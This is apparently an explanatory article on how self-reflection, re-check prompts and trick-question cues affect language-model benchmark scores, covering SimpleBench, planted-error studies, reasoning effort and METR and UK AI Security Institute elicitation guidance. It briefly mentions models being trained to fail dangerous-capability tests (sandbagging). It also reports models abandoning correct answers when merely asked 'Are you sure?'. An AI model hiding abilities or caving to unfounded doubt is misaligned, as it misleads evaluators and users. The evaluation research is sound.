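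*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models can miss the trap in a question even when they have the ability to answer it. In the basic problem, Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most of the other conventional models scored below 40%.

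They then changed only the final question, to "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is the same number and requires the same addition. Models that almost always failed the original question did well on the new one. The models could evidently count Alice among the girls and add one, but they often failed to identify that the original question required this.

Some errors of this kind are visible in the model's own draft. In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) asked seven models how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The correct answer is one. GPT-4 Turbo answered two, but explained that the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. OpenAI's GPT-4o voice model made the same mistake, with much the same explanation, in a transcript from UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem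 with Multiturn conversations* (2025). A plain request to check the answer might be enough to catch this error, because the explanation contradicts the answer.

Other drafts are consistent but answer a different question. Williams and Huckle also altered the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle with a prize behind one of three doors. In the original, the host opens a losing door and offers a switch, and switching improves the player's chances. In their version, the host opens nothing and asks whether the player would like door 2 instead of door 1, so switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus answered the original puzzle and recommended switching. Its argument would be sound for the original, so a reviewer who read only the draft would find little wrong with it. To catch the error, the model has to reread the question and identify that the host never opens a door, and a prompt that warns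 about altered puzzles makes that much more likely.

A general warning may still lead the model to focus on the wrong detail. The January 2025 video *OpenAI Backtracks, Gunning for Superintelligence*, by the maker of SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday reasoning and trick questions, gives an example. A man watches a randomly changing letter on a normal laptop screen and has a remote control that enlarges the font. He has trouble telling W from M, and he backs away until he is a couple of football fields from the laptop. What is his chance of naming the current letter? OpenAI's o1 Pro answered 96%, after reasoning that only W and M would give him trouble. The right answer is 1 in 26, because he can't read the screen at that distance and has to guess.

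A model told only that this is a trick question could easily mistake the W and the M for the trick. A cue that mentions spatial reasoning would help more, and one that mentions the distance would nearly give away the answer. The size of a gain from "a cue" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester publishes the exact wording.

Models can also fail to recognise a good answer when shown one. *RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 677 questions with faulty premises from a Chinese humour forum, such as why a laptop's fan is still loud after someone has pressed the mute button. In one version of the test, models chose between a better and a worse reply to each question. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the better reply about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

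### What trick-question benchmarks found

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7% and the best model, Claude Fable, scores 81.9%. The difference is about four questions, and the human average is rough because it comes from only nine people.

The benchmark's standard prompt already contains a mild cue. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who will "always pick the most realistic answer", and tells it to think step by step. The word "realistic" matters for many of the questions. In one from *Simple Bench Public*, a set of published examples, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes. The realistic number of whole cubes left is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, but the question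 looks like an exercise in averages, and a model can work out how many cubes went in.

SimpleBench also tested some models with a prompt tailored to the benchmark and reports slight improvements. This suggests that better wording could not make up for much of what those models lacked. It doesn't show that cues have little effect, because the standard prompt already included one. Under that standard prompt, newer models have raised the leading score far more, from 41.7% when the benchmark started to 76.4% in November 2025. The questions in *BrainBench* are also still hard for strong models. The best of the eight models that Tang (2026) tested scored 80.3% on its 100 brainteasers.

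Many viewers told SimpleBench's maker that a better prompt would let models such as o1 answer every question correctly. The January 2025 video therefore announced a competition on 20 questions and invited viewers to test whether telling the model it faces a trick question helps. The rules allowed general statements like that one, or a remark that the questions test spatial reasoning, but not hints about particular questions. Weights & Biases' *Welcome, AI Explained fans!* offered prizes for the first perfect scores or, if there were none, for the highest scores by the end of the month.

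The maker's own best prompts had got 12 or 13 of the 20 right. That is 60% to 65%, well above the roughly 40% that the strongest models of the time scored on the whole benchmark, but the figures aren't comparable. Ten of the questions were already public, and someone who tries many prompts on the same 20 questions will tend to find one that suits those questions by luck. Even without these problems, 13 out of 20 could reflect a true score anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

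*A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (Sane and McLean, 2024) reported higher accuracy on SimpleBench with a sequence of prompts and consistency checks. The method combines extra calls, more reasoning and new instructions, so its gains can't be attributed solely to an instruction to check for trick questions.

Williams and Huckle tried something that is easily mistaken for self-reflection. Their 30 questions were meant to be easy for adults, and 14 people averaged 86%, but GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven models, scored only 38%. They then had each model ask clarifying questions, supplied relevant answers, and put the original question again:

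| Model | First score | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16% | 17% |

The average rose by about 11 points. Williams and Huckle count 71 better answers, 128 unchanged and 16 worse. These total 215, although seven models and 30 questions make only 210 answers. The replies gave the models new information, so the gain is not intrinsic self-correction. A model that asks whether the game-show host opens a door, and learns that the host does not, has almost the whole solution. Still, the result shows that several models could use the missing detail once somebody pointed it out. The scores are from 2024, and the sample is so small that the 95% interval for GPT-4 Turbo's first score runs from 23%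 to 55%.

A request to be careful is weaker than a warning about a trap, because it doesn't suggest that the obvious answer is wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues asked the Alice question with three kinds of prompt. One asked only for a particular answer format, one also encouraged careful thought, and one forbade anything except the final number. They also varied the numbers of brothers and sisters, which shouldn't change the difficulty. Under all three prompts, including the one that encouraged careful thought, GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

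### The puzzle instruction in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic once put a cue about altered puzzles in its apps' system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Under the published prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, Claude had to quote every constraint or premise from the user's message word for word before answering a classic puzzle, to check whether the puzzle was a new variant.

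This instruction is better designed than a warning alone because it gives the model a task that should help with an altered puzzle and do little harm with a familiar one. If the model writes that the well is 3 metres deep and the snail climbs 3 metres a day, the two numbers appear close together just before the solution begins. If the well is 10 metres deep, the model copies out an ordinary puzzle, and nothing in the restated facts suggests a trick. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the instruction worked this way in practice.

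Anthropic later removed the instruction, perhaps because newer models no longer needed it. Its place in the system prompt matters as much as its wording when interpreting benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that these prompts are used on the Claude website and mobile apps, and that updates to them don't apply to the API, which other software uses to call the model. Testers often run benchmarks through the API. In early 2025, the Claude app therefore gave the model a cue that a tester sending the same puzzle through the API would have had to add. Without that cue, the benchmark score could have understated how well the app handled altered puzzles.

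### What a warning costs

A model that flags every question as a trick will catch all the real trick questions. To find out whether the prompt has made a model better at recognising them, a tester also needs to know how often it flags a question that has no trick (a false alarm).

Suppose a model catches 50% of trick questions and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. When the prompt says to check for trick questions, it catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 25% of ordinary questions.

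Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. It would describe the model as giving each question a suspicion score and treating the question as a trick if the score is above some threshold. Trick questions get higher scores on average, but some score lower than ordinary questions. The model can catch more tricks by getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart or by lowering its threshold.

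The usual measure of how well it tells them apart is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then:

d′ = z(share of tricks caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For the example:

- without the cue: d′ = 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64
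- with the cue: d′ = 0.842 − (−0.674) = 1.52

The model now flags more questions as tricks but is no better at telling them from ordinary questions. Its threshold has dropped from 1.64 to 0.67 standard deviations above the average ordinary question. If only the threshold had moved and sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 1.64, catching 80% of tricks would have produced a false alarm rate of about 21%, slightly better than the actual 25%. The fall in d′ could be chance, since its standard error would be about 0.22 with 200 questions of each kind. If the model had caught 80% of tricks while false alarms stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen to 2.49, a real improvement.

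A benchmark with only trick questions would report a rise from 50% to 80% in both cases. Whether the cue helps overall depends on how common tricks are. If every caught trick leads to a right answer and every false alarm to a wrong one, and if p is the share of questions that are tricks, then:

change in accuracy = 0.30p − 0.20(1 − p)

The cue has no net effect on accuracy when 40% of the questions are tricks. If only 1% are tricks, then out of 1,000 questions the model gets three more trick questions right and 198 more ordinary questions wrong, so accuracy falls by 19.5 percentage points.

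Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two kinds of question, can rise even when the model gets worse at telling them apart. In the example, it rises from 72.5% to 77.5% although d′ falls. The original threshold was so high that the model missed half the trick questions, so lowering it gained more accuracy on those than it lost on ordinary questions.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports a similar effect in the opposite direction. Three models checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, with and without an earlier round of checking and repair in their context. The earlier round made them more lenient. False alarms on correct solutions fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points, and detection of faulty solutions fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. Balanced accuracy rose, but the models did not get detectably better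 at telling correct solutions from faulty ones.

In the same study, a hand review of 50 false alarms from one model, Ministral, found that 41 were wrong, eight were stricter readings that someone could defend, and one probably exposed an error in the answer key. Since most of the false alarms were real mistakes by the model, becoming more lenient was an improvement in that case.

To measure how often a model mistakes an ordinary question for a trick question, a tester needs ordinary questions that closely resemble trick questions. Zhai and colleagues wrote ordinary versions of 342 of their questions, changing as little as possible, and models got higher ratings on the ordinary versions. These pairs would be a good test of a warning about trick questions if a tester included the warning with both versions and scored each version separately.

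Even carefully written pairs of trick and ordinary questions can have problems. In one trick question, a person who feels hot suggests running, because running faster will make more wind. In the ordinary version, the person suggests turning on the air conditioner, but adds that a lower temperature means a faster wind, which isn't generally true. A warned model that objected to this claim would be right, but a scorer might still record a false alarm. The average ratings from two automatic judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale for about half of the replies compared.

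Two results from other kinds of test suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the translation experiment by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's model (though not Gemini) refused far fewer harmless sentences when it reviewed a finished translation than when it was warned beforehand. It caught offensive sentences equally well both ways, so it was better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart when it had a finished translation to review, with d′ about 1.1 higher.

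In the other case, the design test by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used the review to accept sound recommendations that it had first rejected, even though the review request mentioned the simulator's limitations, which might be expected to make models distrust such recommendations. A cue can apparently prompt a strong model to look more closely and find that a recommendation it doubted is sound, although the extra files it could open may also have helped.

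### "Are you sure?" and other challenges

A user who replies "Are you sure?" suggests that the answer may be wrong without naming a particular kind of error. If people ask this only after wrong answers, it works as oracle feedback. A tester who asks it after every answer gives the model no information about which ones are wrong, and a model that takes the question as a sign of doubt will give up right answers for no reason.

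Models sometimes keep a wrong answer when asked to reconsider it. In an appendix to *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the first version of the study by Nezhurina and colleagues, a user asked models to revise their solution to the Alice question in case it was wrong. Most readily agreed and went through the steps again, but they usually missed the mistake and repeated their answer. Some, including Cohere's Command R+, insisted that the wrong solution was right. These are observations from conversations, not measured rates. They are consistent with the models having trouble noticing the trap, because a general request to reconsider gave no hint that Alice was the missing sister.

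Zhang's comparison of five review instructions on BoolQ is a more controlled test of how strongly a request influences the model. Every version lowered accuracy, and the one Zhang calls neutral lowered it least. But that prompt still favours the first answer, since it tells the model to keep it unless the passage clearly contradicts it. Two other versions tell the model more firmly to keep its answer. The remaining two encourage it to change the answer if the earlier reasoning has any plausible weakness, which almost all reasoning does.

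If these instructions only moved a model's threshold for changing its answer, the firmest request to keep the answer should have come closest to zero loss, because a model that keeps every answer has no loss. Oddly, the neutral version did better. Zhang gives no margins of error for the five averages, so the order may be partly due to chance. Longer or more forceful instructions may also confuse some models. Zhang measured the probability that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the correct answer, and it fell after the review on a substantial share of the questions.

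Zhang's instruction for Corr2Cause, the test about correlation and causation, contains a much more specific cue. It tells the model to reconsider whether the statements logically support the claim, and not to rely on knowledge of the world. This addresses the most tempting mistake in such a test, accepting a causal claim because it sounds plausible. Revision lowered accuracy less often on Corr2Cause than on BoolQ. The cue may have contributed to the difference, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

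Tao and colleagues checked whether their agree-or-disagree wording had caused some of the harm they found on film reviews. They repeated the second pass with a prompt that allowed a change only if the model could identify a specific error. They report that the models then revised far less often and that the loss shrank but did not disappear.

The models were poor at identifying which ratings to change. In the main experiment, they revised wrong ratings between 0.9 and 1.6 times as often as right ones, depending on the model, where a ratio of 1 would mean no discrimination. A stricter instruction could therefore reduce the harm mainly by reducing the number of changes.

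## Does a re-check step still matter for models that reason before they answer?

A reasoning model usually checks its work during the first pass, so a self-reflection step has fewer errors left to catch. The step has still sometimes helped frontier models a lot, but the gains are hard to predict. In the most direct comparison so far, which covered one small model, giving the model more room for its first answer raised accuracy as much as a re-check did and used fewer tokens. Most of what researchers know about how models check their work while reasoning also comes from small models or from models released in 2025 or earlier.

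### What counts as the first pass?

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program marks them, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. If solutions that include an arithmetic check are correct more often, the model learns to check its arithmetic more often, without anyone having to script the checks.

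Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in training data for language models. The median example contained none in ordinary chat datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of text written by reasoning models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar difference in model responses. Models trained to think at length corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for comparison models.

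A reasoning trace can contain several complete answers, so "first pass" could mean the first of these or the one the model finally delivers. The more useful meaning is the first answer a user would receive at a stated effort setting, because users don't act on answers the model abandoned while reasoning, and outsiders often can't see them. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, for example, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) had to study summaries of the reasoning.

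The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and it can greatly affect accuracy. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests models on words whose meaning depends on the context, such as "this" and "here". GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at the "xhigh" setting. The available settings also differ between models. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offer four levels up to xhigh, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stops at high. Even "high" may not mean the same amount of computation on two companies' models.

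### Planted errors and the word "Wait"

Tsui's experiment, the source of the average "blind spot" of 64.5% mentioned earlier, helps explain what training on checks changes. Tsui presented each question and its wrong answer in two ways. In one, the wrong answer appeared in the user's message. In the other, it appeared in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. The wording was identical, so a model that fixed the error in the user's message evidently had the information it needed to fix it in its own reply.

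The questions came in three sets: 286 trivial ones (with answers such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 GSM8K solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder mathematics solutions with mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

On the GSM8K set, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.2% of the time when a planted error was attributed to the user, but 1.9% of the time when the error was attributed to the model, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 97%. When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot of 14 open models without reasoning training shrank by 89.3%.

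| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some fixed their own errors slightly more often than the user's (a negative blind spot). Adding "Wait" raised the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, at 90.8%. Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning text, which reduced its blind spot by 76%.

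These results suggest that ordinary models can correct themselves to some extent but don't do so unless prompted, and that reasoning models have learned to prompt themselves. The results don't show that adding "Wait" would raise an ordinary benchmark score. Every planted answer was wrong, so the experiment measures something like a recovery rate but can't measure a harm rate, which is how often re-checking turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

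Planted errors may also be easier to fix than natural ones. Tsui showed three small models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presented as if a user had made them. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the set of errors. So for models of this size, the blind spot probably explains a small share of real mistakes. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, partly because few companies let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply.

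### Do checks inside the reasoning change the answer?

Models that reason before they answer usually don't change their answer when they re-check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every point in a reasoning trace where a complete answer appears, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy.

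A check that confirms a right answer isn't necessarily a waste, because its result is unknown until it runs. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as its first complete answer appeared, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. It made about a quarter more errors, which many users would not accept for a shorter wait.

The definition also leaves out any check that a model makes before it has a complete answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied such checks in four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. About 85% to 95% of the checks on earlier steps only confirmed them. Long and colleagues call such checking overused. By suppressing the kinds of checks that had seldom found anything before, they used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. But if 15% of checks found an error, a trace with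 20 checks could contain as many as three corrections, and one early correction may save the whole solution.

Both teams found more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones, so the amount of checking in a trace is a poor sign of how much checking the problem needed.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, are more pessimistic about continuing after a first solution. They tested five open models of up to 70 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Based on their published percentages, later solutions corrected only about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions, and spoiled right ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. The percentages omit cases where the first and later solutions were both right, so we can't calculate a harm rate from them. The net loss conflicts with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found. This may be because Kang and colleagues compared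 the first answer with the model's final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues seem to have counted later solutions whether or not the model settled on them.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a more dramatic event, in which a model gives up its approach partway through and tries another. This happened in only about 6.3% of more than a million traces, mostly from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of the traces with such a change and 32.7% of those without. Much of that gap arises because models change course on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 points to about 8.

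They also tried an external second pass, asking each question again with a note that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, for a recovery rate of 23.3% and a harm rate of 22.8%. At those rates, a second pass raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 51%, and a model that started at 80% would have lost about 14 points. The note also told the model to think step by step, and there was no regeneration control.

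A re-check may be worth more in a long conversation than in a typical benchmark. In the two models that *Reasoning Shift* (2026) covers, a long input made self-checks less common and lowered accuracy. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning recovered part of the loss. Benchmark questions are usually short, so their results would not show this effect.

### Training models to reflect better

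Kang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that training models on traces with more reflection mainly improves their first answers. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on traces cut off after one to six answers, with the same total amount of text in each case. The models trained on six-answer traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one-answer traces. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and reflection added only 0.3 points.

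Kang and colleagues then varied the share of training examples in which reflection had corrected a mistake, from none to all. Raising the share did not make the models better at correcting their own mistakes. Training on several ways to reach the same answer may simply teach a model more mathematics.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* describes a more deliberate attempt to teach reflection, in two stages. In the first, a model criticises its own solutions, and the researchers train it only on the critiques that the answer key supports. In the second, GPT-4o scores the model's reflections from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning favours those with high scores. Reflections score highly if they correctly assess the earlier step, pinpoint any error and suggest a fix.

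The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on four mathematics and science tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second. Training the same model on an equal number of its own correct solutions, without critiques, raised the average only to 59.1%, so the critiques seem to have helped. The first stage raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average by just half a point. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and went through only the first stage.

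It is less clear that the models learned to correct themselves. The researchers measure reflection with an "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection phrases that occur in responses with a right final answer, so a pointless "Wait" counts as effective if the answer is right. If every response contained the same number of these phrases, the ratio would equal accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.54, faster than accuracy did. The model may have corrected more errors, or it may have done less fruitless checking in responses that were going to fail anyway.

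### A second call that judges only confidence

A second pass can't make a right answer wrong if it isn't allowed to change the answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of pass in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Then a fresh session read the reasoning and the answer, and gave only a new estimate of the chance that the answer was right.

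One question was what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model guessed from the two men's biographies and answered 1961, with 75% confidence. The right answer is 1969. The second call read the reasoning, noted that it relied on guesses, and cut the confidence to 20%.

Mei and colleagues measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 75% of the time when its stated confidence is 75%. A neutral request to reconsider made calibration slightly worse on average, and requests to look for flaws made it better. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

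More reasoning in the first pass wasn't a reliable substitute for a re-check step. On the science questions of GPQA, higher reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it raised accuracy a little but calibration error much more, and the models' confidence in their wrong answers rose.

The second call can improve calibration without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that is too confident about everything becomes better calibrated if it lowers every confidence estimate by 20 points. Selective revision works only if the estimates fall further for wrong answers than for right ones. The newest models in this experiment date from February 2025, so the experiment needs repeating with newer ones.

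### Re-check the answer or raise the effort?

A developer can use extra computation for a second call or a longer first pass. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the two directly, though only with Qwen3-4B, a very small reasoning model. The first pass had a limit of either 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. In the re-check, which followed the 4,096-token pass, the model was told to test its answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per question in brackets.

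| Test | Short first pass | Short first pass and re-check | Long first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% (4,313) | 75.5% (8,125) | 76.0% (5,124) |
| GSM8K | 93.4% (1,180) | 93.4% (2,932) | 94.5% (1,157) |

On MATH-500, the longer first pass matched the re-check's gains with 37% fewer tokens. Many of the answers that the re-check corrected were unfinished. On GSM8K, the limit had cut off 38 of the 1,319 first attempts, and the re-check raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the finished attempts, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

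Models also need room to reason during the second pass. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies how models respond when a user challenges an answer with a question like "Are you sure?". Allowing a full reply before the final answer, instead of a short one, raised the recovery rate by 6 to 31 points and changed the harm rate far less. A test that allows only an immediate verdict can therefore make a re-check look worse than it is.

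Raising reasoning effort helps some 2026 models more than others. GPT-5.5 showed one of the clearer gains. When Mobini and colleagues asked it for scholarly references, the share they could match to real publications rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, going from low to high effort added 7 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.7 for Claude Opus 5 (which may be noise), and nothing for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests writing advanced mathematics in the proof language Lean, lowering the effort greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

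Extra reasoning, like re-checking, seems least useful when a model lacks a fact. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), raising reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how often Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 answered factual questions correctly. It also made GPT-5.4 accept wrong answers more often when checking them, and its two smaller versions became worse than chance at rejecting them.

The external re-checks of frontier models described earlier had equally uneven results. They ranged from a large gain for GPT-6 Astra to small gains for Gemini Pro and, in Tao and colleagues' study, a slight loss for GPT-5.2.

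*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of reasoning effort and re-checking on frontier models. In each of 248 cases from real research projects, a model saw the project's files and chose between two plans for what to do next. An AI agent had proposed one plan. The other plan incorporated a senior researcher's correction and counted as the right choice. Sun and colleagues ran five models at five effort settings, and also had each model review its medium-effort choice twice. The table shows which of these seven conditions gave each model its best score.

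| Model | Medium effort | Best score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.5% | xhigh effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 46.8% | maximum effort |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 38.1% | high effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 37.7% | medium effort, two reviews |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 52.0% | medium effort, one review |

More reasoning effort worked best for three models, and adding a review worked best for two. More effort could also lower a model's score, as it did for Sol, which fell from 36.1% at the lowest effort setting to 29.2% at the highest.

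Across the five models, the first review changed 422 wrong choices to right and 302 right choices to wrong, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second review corrected 264 choices but made 305 wrong, and the average fell to 42.3%. Terra accounts for nearly all of the first gain, since the other four models improved by only about a third of a percentage point on average. Terra's 52% is roughly what random guessing between two options would produce. A model that starts far below 50% can gain a lot by switching answers at random, so Terra's gain isn't good evidence that it recognised its mistakes.

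Sun and colleagues chose cases on which the models' answers had varied, so the scores don't show how well these models judge research plans in general. They also didn't match the number of tokens across conditions. Whether a re-check or a higher reasoning setting helps a frontier model more for the same computation is still unknown.

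## Is a score after self-reflection fairer, and what does it hide?

A score after self-reflection is the fairer measure of what a model can do when it gets to check its work. It is a poor guide to what people get when they act on first answers, because it doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong or how much they vary from run to run. Even a tester who only wants a model's highest possible score has to mark the first answers too, since self-reflection sometimes lowers the score.

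### Slips and inability

Marking a language model's first answer is a little like marking an exam in which candidates couldn't go back and correct their mistakes. The model can't cross anything out, because every token it writes stays in the text that later tokens depend on. In an ordinary exam, people can check their work and cross out mistakes without losing marks for them, because the examiner marks only what stands at the end.

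Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker says. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has slipped, while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

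Psychologists tell a slip from a lack of ability by removing the likely obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they did know. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the lack of ability seems to be real.

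A self-reflection step could remove an obstacle for a language model in the same way. If the model first answers that the snail gets out of the well on day 3, then changes its answer to day 1 when it rechecks, the first answer was arguably a slip. Firestone's cases come mostly from machine vision, but the argument applies fairly well to language models.

It carries over only if the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A speaker who notices "swimmed" will change it to "swam", but won't change a correct "swam" to "swimmed". A model whose errors are slips should show the same asymmetry, with a high recovery rate and a harm rate near zero. GPT-6 Astra came close to this in the design test, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up most of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

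The comparison with exams is also loose, because candidates check their work within the same time limit and don't get their papers back with instructions to look for trick questions. The nearest equivalent for a model is a generous token limit on the first pass, which lets the model decide how much to check. Reasoning models already work this way, and Dip and colleagues found that a longer first pass did at least as well as a separate re-check.

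### The most a model can do

Safety testers have a stronger reason to allow a second pass. If they are testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, a company may release a dangerous model because its score was too low. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, testers looking for dangerous capabilities need to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute's list of techniques for reaching that limit, known as elicitation techniques, includes refining answers step by step, having copies of a model critique each other, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

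METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that bear directly on re-checking. They tell evaluators to sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on nearly every kind of task, so they don't reflect the model's real limits.
- Real failures have no obvious fix.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks.

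One spurious failure METR describes is a model submitting its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. METR suggests fixing this with more training or a reminder to check carefully. But a model that checks every step until it runs out of tokens is an example of a tradeoff.

By these definitions, a self-reflection step on a question-and-answer benchmark is probably a tradeoff. Reviews have helped on logic puzzles but often lowered scores on BoolQ, so the step is not a fix that works on nearly every kind of task. METR had in mind models that carry out long tasks with tools. A reminder may well help more there, where checking can mean running a program to see if it works. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

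METR also allows evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or to count the failure as a success. Since they do this only for failures, the score can't fall. This is reasonable when estimating the upper limit of a model's ability, and it makes it harder for a developer to hide an ability by training the model to fail the test. But the resulting score isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats measuring average performance and estimating the upper limit as different goals, since the first requires large samples and the second requires best-case performance.

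A tester who wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability still has to score the first answers as well as the revised ones. METR advises using whichever version of a system performs best, which is sometimes the version without a review. For example, scoring only the revised answers would have underestimated Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ by 8.5 points. Voting over several answers or giving the model tools may also produce a higher score than reflection.

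The best of many prompts, as in the SimpleBench competition, may score well partly by luck on those questions, and it may suit one model better than another. METR therefore has evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another. If the score is much higher on the development tasks, the evaluators have probably overfitted their methods to those tasks.

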